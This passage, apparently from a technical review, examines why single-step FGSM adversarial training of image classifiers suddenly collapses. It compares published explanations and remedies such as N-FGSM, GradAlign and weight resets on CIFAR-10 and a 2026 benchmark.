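Clean accuracy falls by about two points for each additional pixel level up to 16/255, and by nearly three beyond that. At 24/255, robust accuracy is only about five points above the 10% that a network would get by always giving the same answer. A very small loss of clean accuracy at a large training size, as in Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network, is therefore a reason to test more carefully.

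Beyond some perturbation size, the original label may no longer be correct. An attacker with an L∞ limit of ε can darken a bright object by ε and brighten its background by ε, so any contrast of up to 2ε can disappear. At 8/255, that is 16 levels out of 255, and only faint details have so little contrast. At 24/255, it is 48 levels, nearly a fifth of the full range, and a pale animal against a pale wall could vanish. Training on such an image with its original label trains the network to predict an animal where none is visible.

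The same reasoning gives a strict limit for pairs of images. If two images from different classes differ by at most 2ε in every pixel value, the image halfway between them is a permitted perturbation of both, so any label a classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them. At ε = 0.5 this applies to every pair. Low-contrast photographs reach this limit at a much smaller ε than the nearly black-and-white MNIST digits, so a perturbation size that is reasonable for one dataset may be meaningless for another.

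## Why does the collapse happen?

Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helped because it made the training perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM always ends at a corner of the cube, while FGSM-RS can also end inside it. A network trained only on corner perturbations might learn to resist only those.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They used ten-step PGD training but moved every finished perturbation to a corner. Over five runs, these networks averaged 50.64% accuracy under PGD-50-10, compared with 50.48% after ordinary PGD training. Training only on corners therefore doesn't reduce robustness if the attack takes several steps to choose them.

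### Shorter perturbations

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own explanation is that the random start makes perturbations shorter. For a step size α between 0 and 2ε, they prove that

average of ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

The second square root contains the average squared change to one coordinate. With α = 1.25ε and a positive slope, the step moves a starting value between −ε and ε to somewhere between 0.25ε and 2.25ε. Clipping reduces 62.5% of these values to ε, which contributes 0.625ε² to the average. The other 37.5% are spread evenly between 0.25ε and ε and contribute 0.164ε². The total is 0.789ε², and its square root is 0.89ε, or about 7/255 per coordinate at ε = 8/255.

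Length matters because the error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance. If the squared length falls by 21%, so does the usual upper bound on the error. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by setting some coordinates of a perturbation to zero, which shortened it without changing its L∞ size. The approximation improved as the L2 length fell, in both an ordinary network and a PGD-trained one.

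If the length of the perturbation is what matters, plain FGSM with a smaller step should do as well as FGSM-RS. With steps of 7/255, it did about as well, reaching 45.35% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 45.60% for FGSM-RS with steps of 10/255. But both results relied on early stopping, so they show how robust the networks became before any collapse, not how long they would have avoided one.

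There are two stronger objections. First, FGSM-RS computes its gradient at the random start, so the error of its linear approximation depends on the distance from that start, not from the clean image. With α = 1.25ε, the typical distance after clipping is √(α² − α³/(3ε)), or about 7.6/255 per coordinate, which is hardly shorter than plain FGSM's 8/255. Second, *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) points out that N-FGSM avoids the collapse with larger perturbations. Shortening the step clearly helps plain FGSM, but it can't be the only way a random start works.

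### Loss of local linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion have better evidence for the part of their account about the shape of the loss. When their ResNet-18 collapsed, its gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the loss was no longer close to linear around each image. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell at the same time.

Gradient alignment is high before training. The researchers prove that a one-layer convolutional network with random weights has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5, in the limit of many filters and image patches, and close to 1 when ε is small. Their ResNet-18 started at 0.85. This explains why FGSM works early in training, and training itself must therefore make the loss more curved.

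A one-layer network with four filters shows how this happens. It collapsed around epoch 6. One filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. Its weights kept growing, unlike those of the other three. Setting this filter to zero after the collapse raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its earlier value.

The filter has this effect because of the ReLU that follows it, which outputs zero for negative inputs. Only positions with a positive input contribute to the gradient. On a clean image, the filter's output was mostly negative, so few positions were active. Slight random noise activated nearly half of them. If all positions have equal outgoing weights, the gradient alignment for a single filter is

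(positions active in both images) / √( positions active in the clean image × positions active in the noisy image )

If 1 of 100 positions is active in the clean image and 50 are active in the noisy one, alignment is at most 1/√50, or about 0.14. A tiny change to the input has then replaced nearly all the terms in the gradient.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find any such filter in deep networks, so the four-filter case shows one way collapse can happen, which may not be the usual one. In their ImageNet run at 6/255, FGSM-RS collapsed and plain FGSM did not, which doesn't fit the idea that a random start protects local linearity.

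Measurements within an epoch suggest that the bending comes before the loss of robustness. Pan found that the cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction decayed from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and that accuracy under PGD fell only afterward. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports another early sign, that even before the collapse the training attack lowers the loss on a few examples instead of raising it.

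The GradAlign penalty can prevent the collapse, so the bending of the loss is probably part of the cause. This doesn't explain why training bends the loss.

### Features that are easy to learn but not robust

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for the answer in the images. They suspected that a network collapses to avoid learning complicated robust features when simpler ones give high accuracy. Since nobody can cleanly separate the two kinds of feature in real photographs, they added simple ones of their own:

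new image = x + β·v(y)

Here v(y) is a fixed, smooth pattern of +1s and −1s for class y, and β is its strength. The pattern reveals the label, but an attacker with a large enough ε can erase it.

The researchers trained networks with FGSM on the altered CIFAR-10 images. At training sizes of 4/255 and 6/255, where the original images cause no collapse, the result depended on β:

- When β was much smaller than ε, the network ignored the patterns and was about as robust as usual.
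- When β was much larger than ε, the patterns alone were enough for robust classification.
- When β was close to ε, the network collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

They also induced the collapse on CIFAR-100, SVHN and two higher-resolution datasets, in a wider network, and with L2 perturbations, so a peculiarity of one dataset is unlikely to explain it.

To find out which features the networks used, the researchers tested them on the original images and on images carrying the pattern of a wrong class. With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, the network from ordinary training relied only on the patterns, while the PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the original image content. The FGSM-trained network also used both until it collapsed around epoch 8, and then relied only on the patterns.

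Combining the two kinds of feature seems to increase the curvature of the loss. Curvature, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives and averaged over 100 training images, rose steeply under both FGSM and PGD training before epoch 8. PGD training then kept it under control, but under FGSM it continued to rise until it was 100 times as high. The same divergence occurred on unaltered CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

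In the most informative experiment, the researchers removed the overlap between the patterns and the images. They subtracted from every image whatever part could be built from the patterns, then added the patterns as before. The patterns still revealed the labels, but FGSM training no longer collapsed at any combination of β and ε they tried, and curvature stayed low. Easy features alone are evidently not enough to cause the collapse.

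They propose the following sequence:

1. To resist the attack, the network combines easy, non-robust features with harder, robust ones.
2. Combining them makes the network more non-linear.
3. Once the loss is curved enough for FGSM to fail, training no longer rewards robustness, and the network returns to the easy features.

The experiments with added patterns are the best causal evidence available, because the researchers made the collapse appear and disappear by changing the data. It is less certain that the same explanation holds for natural images. When the researchers removed fine detail from CIFAR-10 images, FGSM training at 8/255 no longer collapsed and reached 47.0% robust accuracy, but at 16/255 it still collapsed to 0%. Fine detail may therefore contribute to the collapse at 8/255, but it isn't the only feature responsible.

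The induced collapse was also sometimes more severe than the natural one. After the induced collapse on a 100-class version of ImageNet, even PGD failed to find harmful perturbations, although AutoAttack found some.

### Large weights in the early layers

In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for the shortcut inside the network. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM-RS at 16/255 and added small random changes to the weights of one layer at a time. Before the collapse, the loss was less sensitive to changes in the early layers than in the later ones. As the collapse began, sensitivity rose first in the early layers, which ended up the most sensitive. The largest singular values of these layers' filters, which measure how strongly a filter can amplify its input, nearly tripled.

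Lin and colleagues then removed weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network. Removing small weights changed little, but removing the largest 10% lowered accuracy under FGSM by 22 points and raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%. Removing large weights from the last layers had less effect. They concluded that large weights in the early layers form "pseudo-robust shortcuts" that defeat FGSM without giving real robustness.

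The drop under FGSM supports this, but the recovery under PGD is too small to be strong evidence. A network damaged so that it gave every image the same label would score 10% under any attack. The test would be convincing only if the network regained substantial robustness while keeping high clean accuracy.

### Perturbations as triggers

Label leaking raised the possibility that the network infers the correct label from the perturbation itself. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea by comparing the collapse to a backdoor attack. In such an attack, someone plants a pattern, called a trigger, in some training images so that the network later gives a chosen label whenever the pattern appears. A related technique adds perturbations to all the training images but keeps their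 labels correct. Networks trained on these images learn the perturbations and do badly on clean images, which makes the dataset useless to anyone who copies it.

If FGSM perturbations act as triggers, they should share a pattern within each class. Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and added a loss term that favours perturbations far from their class average. The table gives results at the end of training for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. FGSM-MEP is a variant of FGSM that starts from perturbations accumulated over earlier epochs.

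| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 80.8% | 76.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM-RS with the added term | 73.3% | 44.2% | 21.0% | 14.8% |
| FGSM-MEP | 88.1% | 80.0% | 3.7% | 0.1% |
| FGSM-MEP with the added term | 59.7% | 42.0% | 31.0% | 22.2% |

The term also prevented the collapse in a second network and on CIFAR-100. But many unrelated changes to training prevent the collapse, so this doesn't prove that triggers cause it. The term depends on the signs of gradients, which don't change when the weights move slightly. As written, it therefore provides almost no gradient for updating the weights, so its effect depends on how the code handles the sign function.

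Two of Zhao and colleagues' own measurements fit the trigger account poorly. Perturbations from different classes were clearly distinct in a healthy network but overlapped after the collapse, although triggers should have made them easier to tell apart. The researchers infer that the triggers are only a small part of each perturbation. Perturbations within a class were also less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training.

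Their attempts at repair offer more support for the comparison with backdoors. After a collapse, they trained the network on clean images for one epoch, as one would to remove a backdoor. This restored robustness, though the collapse tended to return.

They also found that collapsed networks contain weights far from their layer's average, and that penalising these outliers prevents the collapse. The same penalty helped ordinary networks learn from a dataset with planted perturbations. With perturbations of 6/255, it raised clean accuracy from 10.1% to 86.5%, nearly as high as with adversarial training. At 8/255, accuracy reached only 46.6%, compared with 86.3% for adversarial training, so the collapse and the failure to learn from planted perturbations are similar over a limited range at best.

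### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, link the collapse to the loss of features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. To measure how much a network relies on shared features, they recorded how much each feature in its last hidden layer contributed to the score of the correct class, averaged these contributions over the attacked images of each class, and summed the positive cosine similarities between the averages of different classes.

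In single-step training, this score rose until the network was at its most robust, then fell to 2.1 after the collapse. It fell much less in multi-step training with robust overfitting, from 25.6 at the best epoch to 9.0 at the last.

The fall in scores might be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. Networks with ordinary training also have low scores and, like collapsed networks, have no robustness. Wei and colleagues didn't try to preserve shared features during single-step training, and most of their evidence concerns multi-step training. Their theoretical argument, which also assumes training against worst-case perturbations, shows that a strong attack can make a simple model drop shared features, whereas in the collapse the training attack becomes weak.

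### Weight drift

The other explanations leave open how the weights get from a robust state to a collapsed one. Pan's 2026 preprint, which has a single author, tracks this path in a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Every 100 batches, Pan saved the current weights w and a running average w̄ of them, updated after each batch as

w̄ ← 0.9995·w̄ + 0.0005·w

Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network with averaged weights kept 44% to 46% under PGD throughout. (This requires recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics for the averaged weights. With the old statistics, that network does no better than chance.)

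Pan then tested networks along the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones:

w(s) = w̄ + s·(w − w̄), with s from 0 to 1

The training loss, measured with a new attack at each point, varied by at most 7.5% along the line. For checkpoints after the collapse, accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, mostly beyond s = 0.6. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training does little to push them back.

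The small change in loss may be partly due to label smoothing. The training protocol uses a smoothing value of 0.4. If this spreads 40% of each target label evenly over the ten classes, the average loss can't fall below about 1.44, while a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.30. A change of 7.5% at a loss of 1.9 is about a sixth of the range between these two values. That isn't negligible, but it is still modest compared with the loss of robustness.

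Pan also argues informally that averaging cancels the drift, because random movements in different directions offset each other. This argument depends on the average moving closer to its starting point while the current weights wander further away. But in a simple random walk, the running average also wanders away, just more slowly. A simpler explanation is that the average lags behind the current weights, since 100 batches replace only about 5% of it under this update rule. In the 11 benchmark runs on CIFAR-10 that collapsed, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and did not collapse in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights eventually collapsed in all nine runs Pan could check.

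Images also become vulnerable at different times during the collapse. Of the validation images on which the network was initially robust, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These early images had smaller margins between the correct class and the nearest competing class. The order was similar in a separate training run, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

### Resetting the weights

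Pan's remedy replaces the current weights with their average when robustness drops:

1. After each epoch, measure accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images.
2. If it is more than eight points below its best value so far, set w to w̄.
3. Wait at least three epochs before another reset, and make no more than five in total.

In healthy runs, the drop never exceeded 6.5 points, while the first bad epoch of every collapse brought a drop of at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of eight points gave a final accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack. Raising the threshold to ten delayed the reset by one epoch, by which time the averaged weights had also deteriorated, and the final accuracy was 7.94%. Resetting the same run at a fixed epoch, without any monitoring, gave 49.99%, so it was the averaged weights that rescued the run.

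These results come from Pan's method that trains on both clean and perturbed images. With plain FGSM, resets gave only 38.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as the benchmark's 37.3% without them. When Pan removed the limit on resets, 68 occurred in 100 epochs. Pan attributes this to plain FGSM persistently pushing the weights in one direction, so that the average eventually follows them.

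The argument for resets assumes that the weights drift in no persistent direction. A reset can return them to a robust region, but it doesn't remove whatever pushed them out. If plain FGSM training pushes the weights steadily in one direction, random drift doesn't fully explain the collapse there. This is a difficulty for the theory because Pan observed the collapse most closely in plain FGSM training, measuring the path to it and finding that the average stayed robust through the collapse itself.

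The evidence for the remedy is also weak. None of the four final CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, but three of them never needed a reset, and Pan notes that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Monitoring can miss a failure too. One network kept 59.2% accuracy under PGD on the held-out images, while its accuracy on the test images fell to 25.6% under a 50-step attack.

### Which explanations are compatible?

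Several of these accounts can be true together. Combining easy and robust features could make the loss more curved, and large weights could be how a particular network produces that curvature. Once the single-step attack fails, the network no longer needs features that only help it resist attacks, which would explain why shared features disappear. Mehouachi and Jabari's proposal that the collapse depends on how concentrated the gradient is could also fit, since that concentration could affect when a single step becomes unreliable.

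The accounts differ more on what moves the weights towards collapse. If the collapse is a shortcut, training moves towards it because it makes the task easier. If it is random drift, training has no such tendency, and larger batches or a lower learning rate should delay the collapse by reducing the noise in each update. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' experiments suggest that the data creates this tendency, since removing the overlap between features stopped the collapse under the same training method. Noise probably still affects the timing, because runs with identical settings can end differently near the limit.

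Findings also conflict on where in the network the damage lies. Lin and colleagues found the greatest sensitivity in the first layers, but Pan found the largest weight changes in the last two stages. The measurements differ in training method and perturbation size, and a small change to an early layer can have large effects in later layers. Still, when Pan restored the parts of the network that had changed most, accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. This suggests the damage is spread widely in deep networks, unlike in the four-filter network.

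Of these accounts, only the trigger account predicts that perturbations from a collapsed network should carry usable information about the label. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that FGSM perturbations became noisy after the collapse and no longer lined up with the patterns the researchers had added, but noise-like perturbations could still differ systematically between classes. A more direct test would be to add a perturbation computed for one image to an image of another class. If perturbations work as triggers, the collapsed network's prediction should shift towards the first image's class.

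## Which changes to training prevent the collapse?

The simplest remedy is to keep a copy of the network from before the collapse, without changing the training method. Pan and Yao in effect did this with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10. During 100 epochs of training, they measured accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images and kept the version with the highest score. It had 69.2% clean accuracy and 37.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. N-FGSM, the variant with stronger noise, reached 78.6% and 47.8% in the same tests.

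Early stopping gave about nine points less clean accuracy and ten points less robust accuracy than N-FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's early-stopped FGSM network had a similar clean accuracy, 71.1%. Early stopping skips the epochs with a low learning rate, when accuracy usually improves a lot.

Other remedies try to keep training healthy to the end. Some change the perturbations and others add a penalty to the loss. (Mehouachi and Jabari change the norm of the training step, which depends on how the norm affects the collapse.)

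### Stronger noise without clipping

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced, makes two changes to FGSM-RS. It draws the random start from a larger cube, and it doesn't clip the result back to the ε-ball:

δ = η + α·sign(∇L(θ, x + η, y)), with each coordinate of η uniform between −k and k

The default settings are k = 2ε and α = ε. Each coordinate then changes by between −ε and 3ε, where positive values are in the direction of the slope. Half of the coordinates move by more than ε, and a quarter move against the slope. If the noise doesn't affect the signs of the slopes, the typical Euclidean length of the perturbation is 1.53 times that of a plain FGSM step, compared with 0.89 times for FGSM-RS.

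De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation, like random cropping, and so as separate from the attack. On this view, the attack starts from the noisy image and need not be clipped back towards the original. Clipping would also weaken the attack. With the default settings, a coordinate whose noise already exceeds ε in the direction of the gradient step would end at ε with or without that step. Averaged over all starting values, clipping would halve the gradient step's contribution.

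Experiments at 8/255 agree with this. Clipping lowered robust accuracy, and lowered it more when the noise was stronger. Without clipping, the noise had to be strong to prevent the collapse at larger perturbation sizes. After N-FGSM training, the loss surface looked about as smooth as after training with an explicit penalty on curvature, so the noise probably penalizes curvature indirectly.

N-FGSM uses two gradient computations, the same number as FGSM. On CIFAR-10 it prevented the collapse at perturbation sizes up to 24/255, the largest that de Jorge and colleagues tested, though both clean and robust accuracy were low at that size.

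### Leaving out unreliable coordinates

ZeroGrad, which Zeinab Golgooni and colleagues proposed in 2021, starts from a random point and then moves only the coordinates with large gradients. A parameter q between 0 and 1 sets the cut-off, and the recommended step is 2ε.

Teymourian and colleagues explain why this helps with a second-order approximation. Moving coordinate i by α should raise the loss by about α|gᵢ|, but curvature adds a term that grows with α². Where |gᵢ| is small, negative curvature can easily outweigh the expected gain, so that the step lowers the loss. Leaving such coordinates unchanged only slightly reduces the predicted rise in loss. For the gradient (3, 1, 0.5, 0.1), dropping the last coordinate reduces the predicted rise under an L∞ bound from 4.6ε to 4.5ε.

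ZeroGrad trains about as fast as FGSM, but it depends heavily on q. De Jorge and colleagues chose the best q for every dataset and perturbation size, and with this tuning ZeroGrad did not collapse at any size up to 16/255. It was less robust than N-FGSM, especially at large sizes.

MultiGrad, from the same group as ZeroGrad, computes gradients at three random points near the image and changes only the coordinates where all three gradients have the same sign. This takes four gradient computations per image instead of two, and about three times the memory if the three points are processed in parallel. In Teymourian and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, networks trained with MultiGrad kept 36.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD at 12/255, but their accuracy collapsed to zero at 16/255.

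### Choosing the size for each image

ATAS takes shorter steps on images with large gradients. Its average step was safe at 8/255, but in Teymourian and colleagues' runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 41.9% at 8/255 to 12.1% at 12/255, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. The method adds almost no training time, but it stores a perturbation for every training image. Teymourian and colleagues could not fit it on their graphics card for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels.

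Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, adjust the perturbation size for each image according to the network's confidence in the correct label. They first split each CIFAR-10 batch into four groups by confidence, then raised the size from 8/255 to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training withstood the increase for the group with the highest confidence. A collapse was much more likely when they raised the size for the group with the lowest confidence, most of which the network already misclassified.

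Their method therefore sets the size for image i by its rank rᵢ in a batch of B images:

εᵢ = ε + κ·[ tanh(rᵢ − τ) − tanh(B − τ − rᵢ) ]

With ε = 8/255, κ = 2/255, τ = 8 and B = 128, about eight images at one end of the ranking get a size of 4/255, eight at the other end get 12/255, and the rest stay at 8/255. (The researchers intend the larger sizes for confident images, but they rank images from most to least confident, which gives the reverse. The ranks have to run the other way.)

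In one comparison, the full method had 59.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 8/255, and N-FGSM had 48.5%. Changing the perturbation sizes probably explains only a small part of this difference. When the researchers reduced the size to 4/255 for only the images the network was least confident about, clean accuracy rose by 1.1 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.5 points. The full method also softens the labels, changes them for misclassified images and penalises differences between the network's outputs before and after the adversarial step.

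### A second-order step size

SORA, Teymourian and colleagues' own method, estimates how far a step can go before the loss starts to fall. Let g be the gradient at the random start and p its sign. Along p, the loss at first rises at a rate of ‖g‖₁. After a step of length α the rate is p·g′, where g′ is the gradient at the perturbed image. If the loss is quadratic along this line, its rate of change follows a straight line too, and reaches zero at

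α* = α / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁)

If the rate halves over the step, for example, the loss peaks at twice the step's length. If the rate doesn't fall, the loss keeps rising, so the best step is the longest one allowed.

Ordinary training already computes g for the attack, and it can obtain g′ almost for free while updating the weights. By then it's too late to change the step for that batch, so SORA applies the estimate to later batches:

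1. Start from a random point within ±ε and compute the gradient.
2. For each coordinate, draw a step length uniformly between 0 and α*, and move in the direction of the slope. Clip only to valid pixel values.
3. Update the weights, and read off g′.
4. Update a running average v of p·g′/‖g‖₁, giving the new value a weight of 5%.
5. Set α* to 0.02/(1 − v), but no more than 2ε.

The constant 0.02, about 5/255, replaces α in the formula for stability. At ε = 8/255, the limit of 2ε applies unless v is below about 0.68. Training again takes two gradient computations per image.

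The cosine between the two gradients, which Teymourian and colleagues call PertAlign, also gives an early warning of the collapse. In one FGSM run it began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Gradient alignment dropped at the same time, but measuring it takes extra computation. A warning that takes little computation could make other remedies more practical, such as a 2020 method by Bai Li and colleagues that switches to PGD training when accuracy under PGD falls.

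On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step for almost all of training. With that step, it amounts to a random start and random step lengths without clipping, which is close to N-FGSM. SORA and N-FGSM had nearly equal accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 (43.8% and 44.0%). At 16/255, the largest size tested, SORA had higher clean accuracy (67.7% against 61.2%) but lower accuracy under ten-step PGD (27.1% against 29.2%).

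On PathMNIST, a set of small colour images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, removing the adaptive step lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Using the same step length for every coordinate lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which weakens the researchers' claim that variety in step lengths is important. The constants also matter more on PathMNIST than on CIFAR-10. Raising the constant 0.02 to 0.05 cut accuracy under PGD to 19.9%.

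### Starting from earlier perturbations

Xiaojun Jia and colleagues took another approach in 2022 with FGSM-PGI, which starts from perturbations that earlier training steps found. In its basic form the idea is

δ_new = clip( δ_old + α·sign(∇L(θ, x + δ_old, y)), −ε, ε )

where δ_old is the stored perturbation for the same image. Over several epochs the image receives something like a multi-step attack, spread out over time, though the weights change between steps.

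Storage is the main drawback. Storing one perturbation for every training image takes about 0.6 gigabytes for CIFAR-10 and 4.9 for Tiny-ImageNet, at four bytes per value. In Pan and Yao's tests, FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 gigabytes on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 for plain FGSM, and took 1.3 times as long to train on CIFAR-10. FGSM-UAP avoids most of the storage by starting from a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a network on many images. It was only half a point less robust than FGSM-PGI on CIFAR-10.

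Good results at 8/255 may not hold for larger perturbations. FGSM-MEP also starts from accumulated perturbations, but it collapsed at 16/255 in the backdoor experiments by Zhao's group.

### Penalties on curvature

GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, adds a penalty when gradient alignment is low:

L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ·[ 1 − cos( ∇L(θ, x, y), ∇L(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here δ is the single-step perturbation and η is random noise within ±ε. The penalty is zero if the two gradients point the same way and λ if they are at right angles.

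In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on CIFAR-10, GradAlign gave 47.58% accuracy under PGD-50-10 at 8/255 and 28.88% at 16/255, the largest perturbation size they tried. Ten-step PGD training gave 50.04% and 33.24% at the same sizes.

GradAlign's penalty slows training because it contains gradients, so updating the weights requires differentiating a second time. De Jorge and colleagues put the training time at three times that of FGSM. Pan and Yao measured 2.8 times on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 times on Tiny-ImageNet, where GradAlign took about 10 hours and multi-step PGD training took about 8.

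ELLE, which Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues published in 2024, measures linearity from values of the loss alone. It draws two random points a and b in the ε-ball around the image and a third point c on the line between them, a fraction t of the way from a to b. The penalty is

λ·[ L(c) − (1 − t)·L(a) − t·L(b) ]²

If the loss is linear between a and b, interpolating between their losses gives the exact loss at the third point, and the penalty is zero. Suppose instead that the loss is 2 + s − 2s³ for a perturbation s between −1 and 1, with a at −1 and b at 1. The losses at a and b are then 3 and 1. A quarter of the way from a to b, linear interpolation predicts 2.5 but the loss is 1.75, so the squared error is 0.56. Halfway along, the predicted and actual losses are both 2, so the error is zero even though the loss is curved. A single draw can therefore miss strong curvature, and the method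 relies on many draws over the course of training.

ELLE took 1.5 times as long as FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet. At 8/255, Teymourian and colleagues measured ELLE's accuracy under AutoAttack at 40.6%, about two points below GradAlign's, while its clean accuracy was slightly higher. They write that ELLE also works for larger perturbations, but they did not train with it above 8/255. In wider networks, ELLE's penalty sometimes grew so large that the computation overflowed and training failed.

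### Penalties on changed outputs

Nuclear-norm adversarial training (NuAT), introduced by Gaurang Sriramanan and colleagues in 2021, penalises changes in the network's outputs across a whole batch:

L(θ, x, y) + λ·‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖*

F(x) is the matrix of class scores, with one row per image. ‖·‖* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. The method needs extra forward passes but no second derivative, and took 1.5 times as long as FGSM on CIFAR-10.

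A 2023 method by Runqi Lin and colleagues, AAER, looks for a symptom of the collapse. It calls an example abnormal if the gradient step lowered its loss instead of raising it. With n abnormal examples in a batch of m, the penalty is

λ₁·(n/m)·[ λ₂·A + λ₃·max(B − C, 0) ]

where A is the average fall in loss on the abnormal examples, and B and C are the average squared changes in class scores on abnormal and normal examples. AAER adds almost nothing to the training time.

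When a run produces no abnormal examples, the AAER penalty is zero and training is the same as without it. This seems to have happened with one network on TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale images of kidney cells, where N-FGSM had the same scores to two decimal places with and without AAER. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, adding AAER did harm. Clean accuracy averaged 33.0% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 32.6 points, which is what one run at 79% and two at 10% would give. Two of the networks had apparently learned to give every image the same label.

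There is good evidence for both penalties only at 8/255.

### The FastAT benchmark

Papers that introduce a new method usually include a comparison in which it does best, and those comparisons differ in network, schedule and attack. Pan and Yao tried to remove these differences in their April 2026 benchmark. They rewrote more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained each three times from different random seeds, for 100 epochs, without extra data. The network was a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets and a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet. All the single-step methods used the same label smoothing and weight averaging.

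The paper never states the perturbation size, but it is almost certainly 8/255, because Pan later compared his own method with the same results at that size. The table lists some of these results, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack and training time relative to plain FGSM.

| Training | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Robust, CIFAR-100 | Robust, Tiny-ImageNet | Time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
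| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 1.0 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.7% | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 1.0 |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 32.5% | 21.2% | 18.8% | 1.5 |
| ZeroGrad | 75.9% | 45.9% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 1.0 |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 77.7% | 47.4% | 22.7% | – | 0.9 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 2.8 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5% | 48.6% | 26.2% | 18.7% | 0.9 |
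| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% | 49.9% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 1.3 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 1.3 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 1.5 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 3.5 |

LIET, which tries to keep label information out of training, has the best single-step results overall. FGSM-PGI is close behind, and FGSM-RS-CS, which aims for smoother convergence, is the fastest of the strong methods. Pan and Yao developed LIET and FGSM-UAP themselves, with colleagues, which doesn't invalidate the ranking but makes an outside replication useful. Pan's later method, which resets weights, reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10.

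Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. This holds when the comparison is with their PGD network without weight averaging, which had 44.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the single-step networks use weight averaging, so the fair comparison is with the PGD network that also uses it, in the last row of the table. No single-step method beats that network on either CIFAR dataset. LIET leads it by 0.1 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which is within the variation between runs.

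Some collapses also don't show up in the benchmark's scores, because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD. A run that collapses late is therefore scored on a checkpoint from before the collapse. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of FGSM-RS under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, which suggests that its runs reached very different levels of robustness before they collapsed or finished training.

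ELLE's standard deviation was 25.3 points. If two of its three runs had similar results, those two had about 47% each and the third had about 3%. The same calculation suggests that the third network still had about 47% accuracy under ten-step PGD, so the check used to select the checkpoint could not have exposed the problem. NuAT was stable on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy varied by 14.4 points.

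Accuracy can easily differ more between studies than between methods. N-FGSM has 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in Teymourian and colleagues' results, 44.5% in Zhao and colleagues' and 47.8% in Pan and Yao's. Weight averaging and label smoothing probably account for much of the gap. A new method with a reported accuracy of 47% is therefore not necessarily better than N-FGSM.

### Other networks and other images

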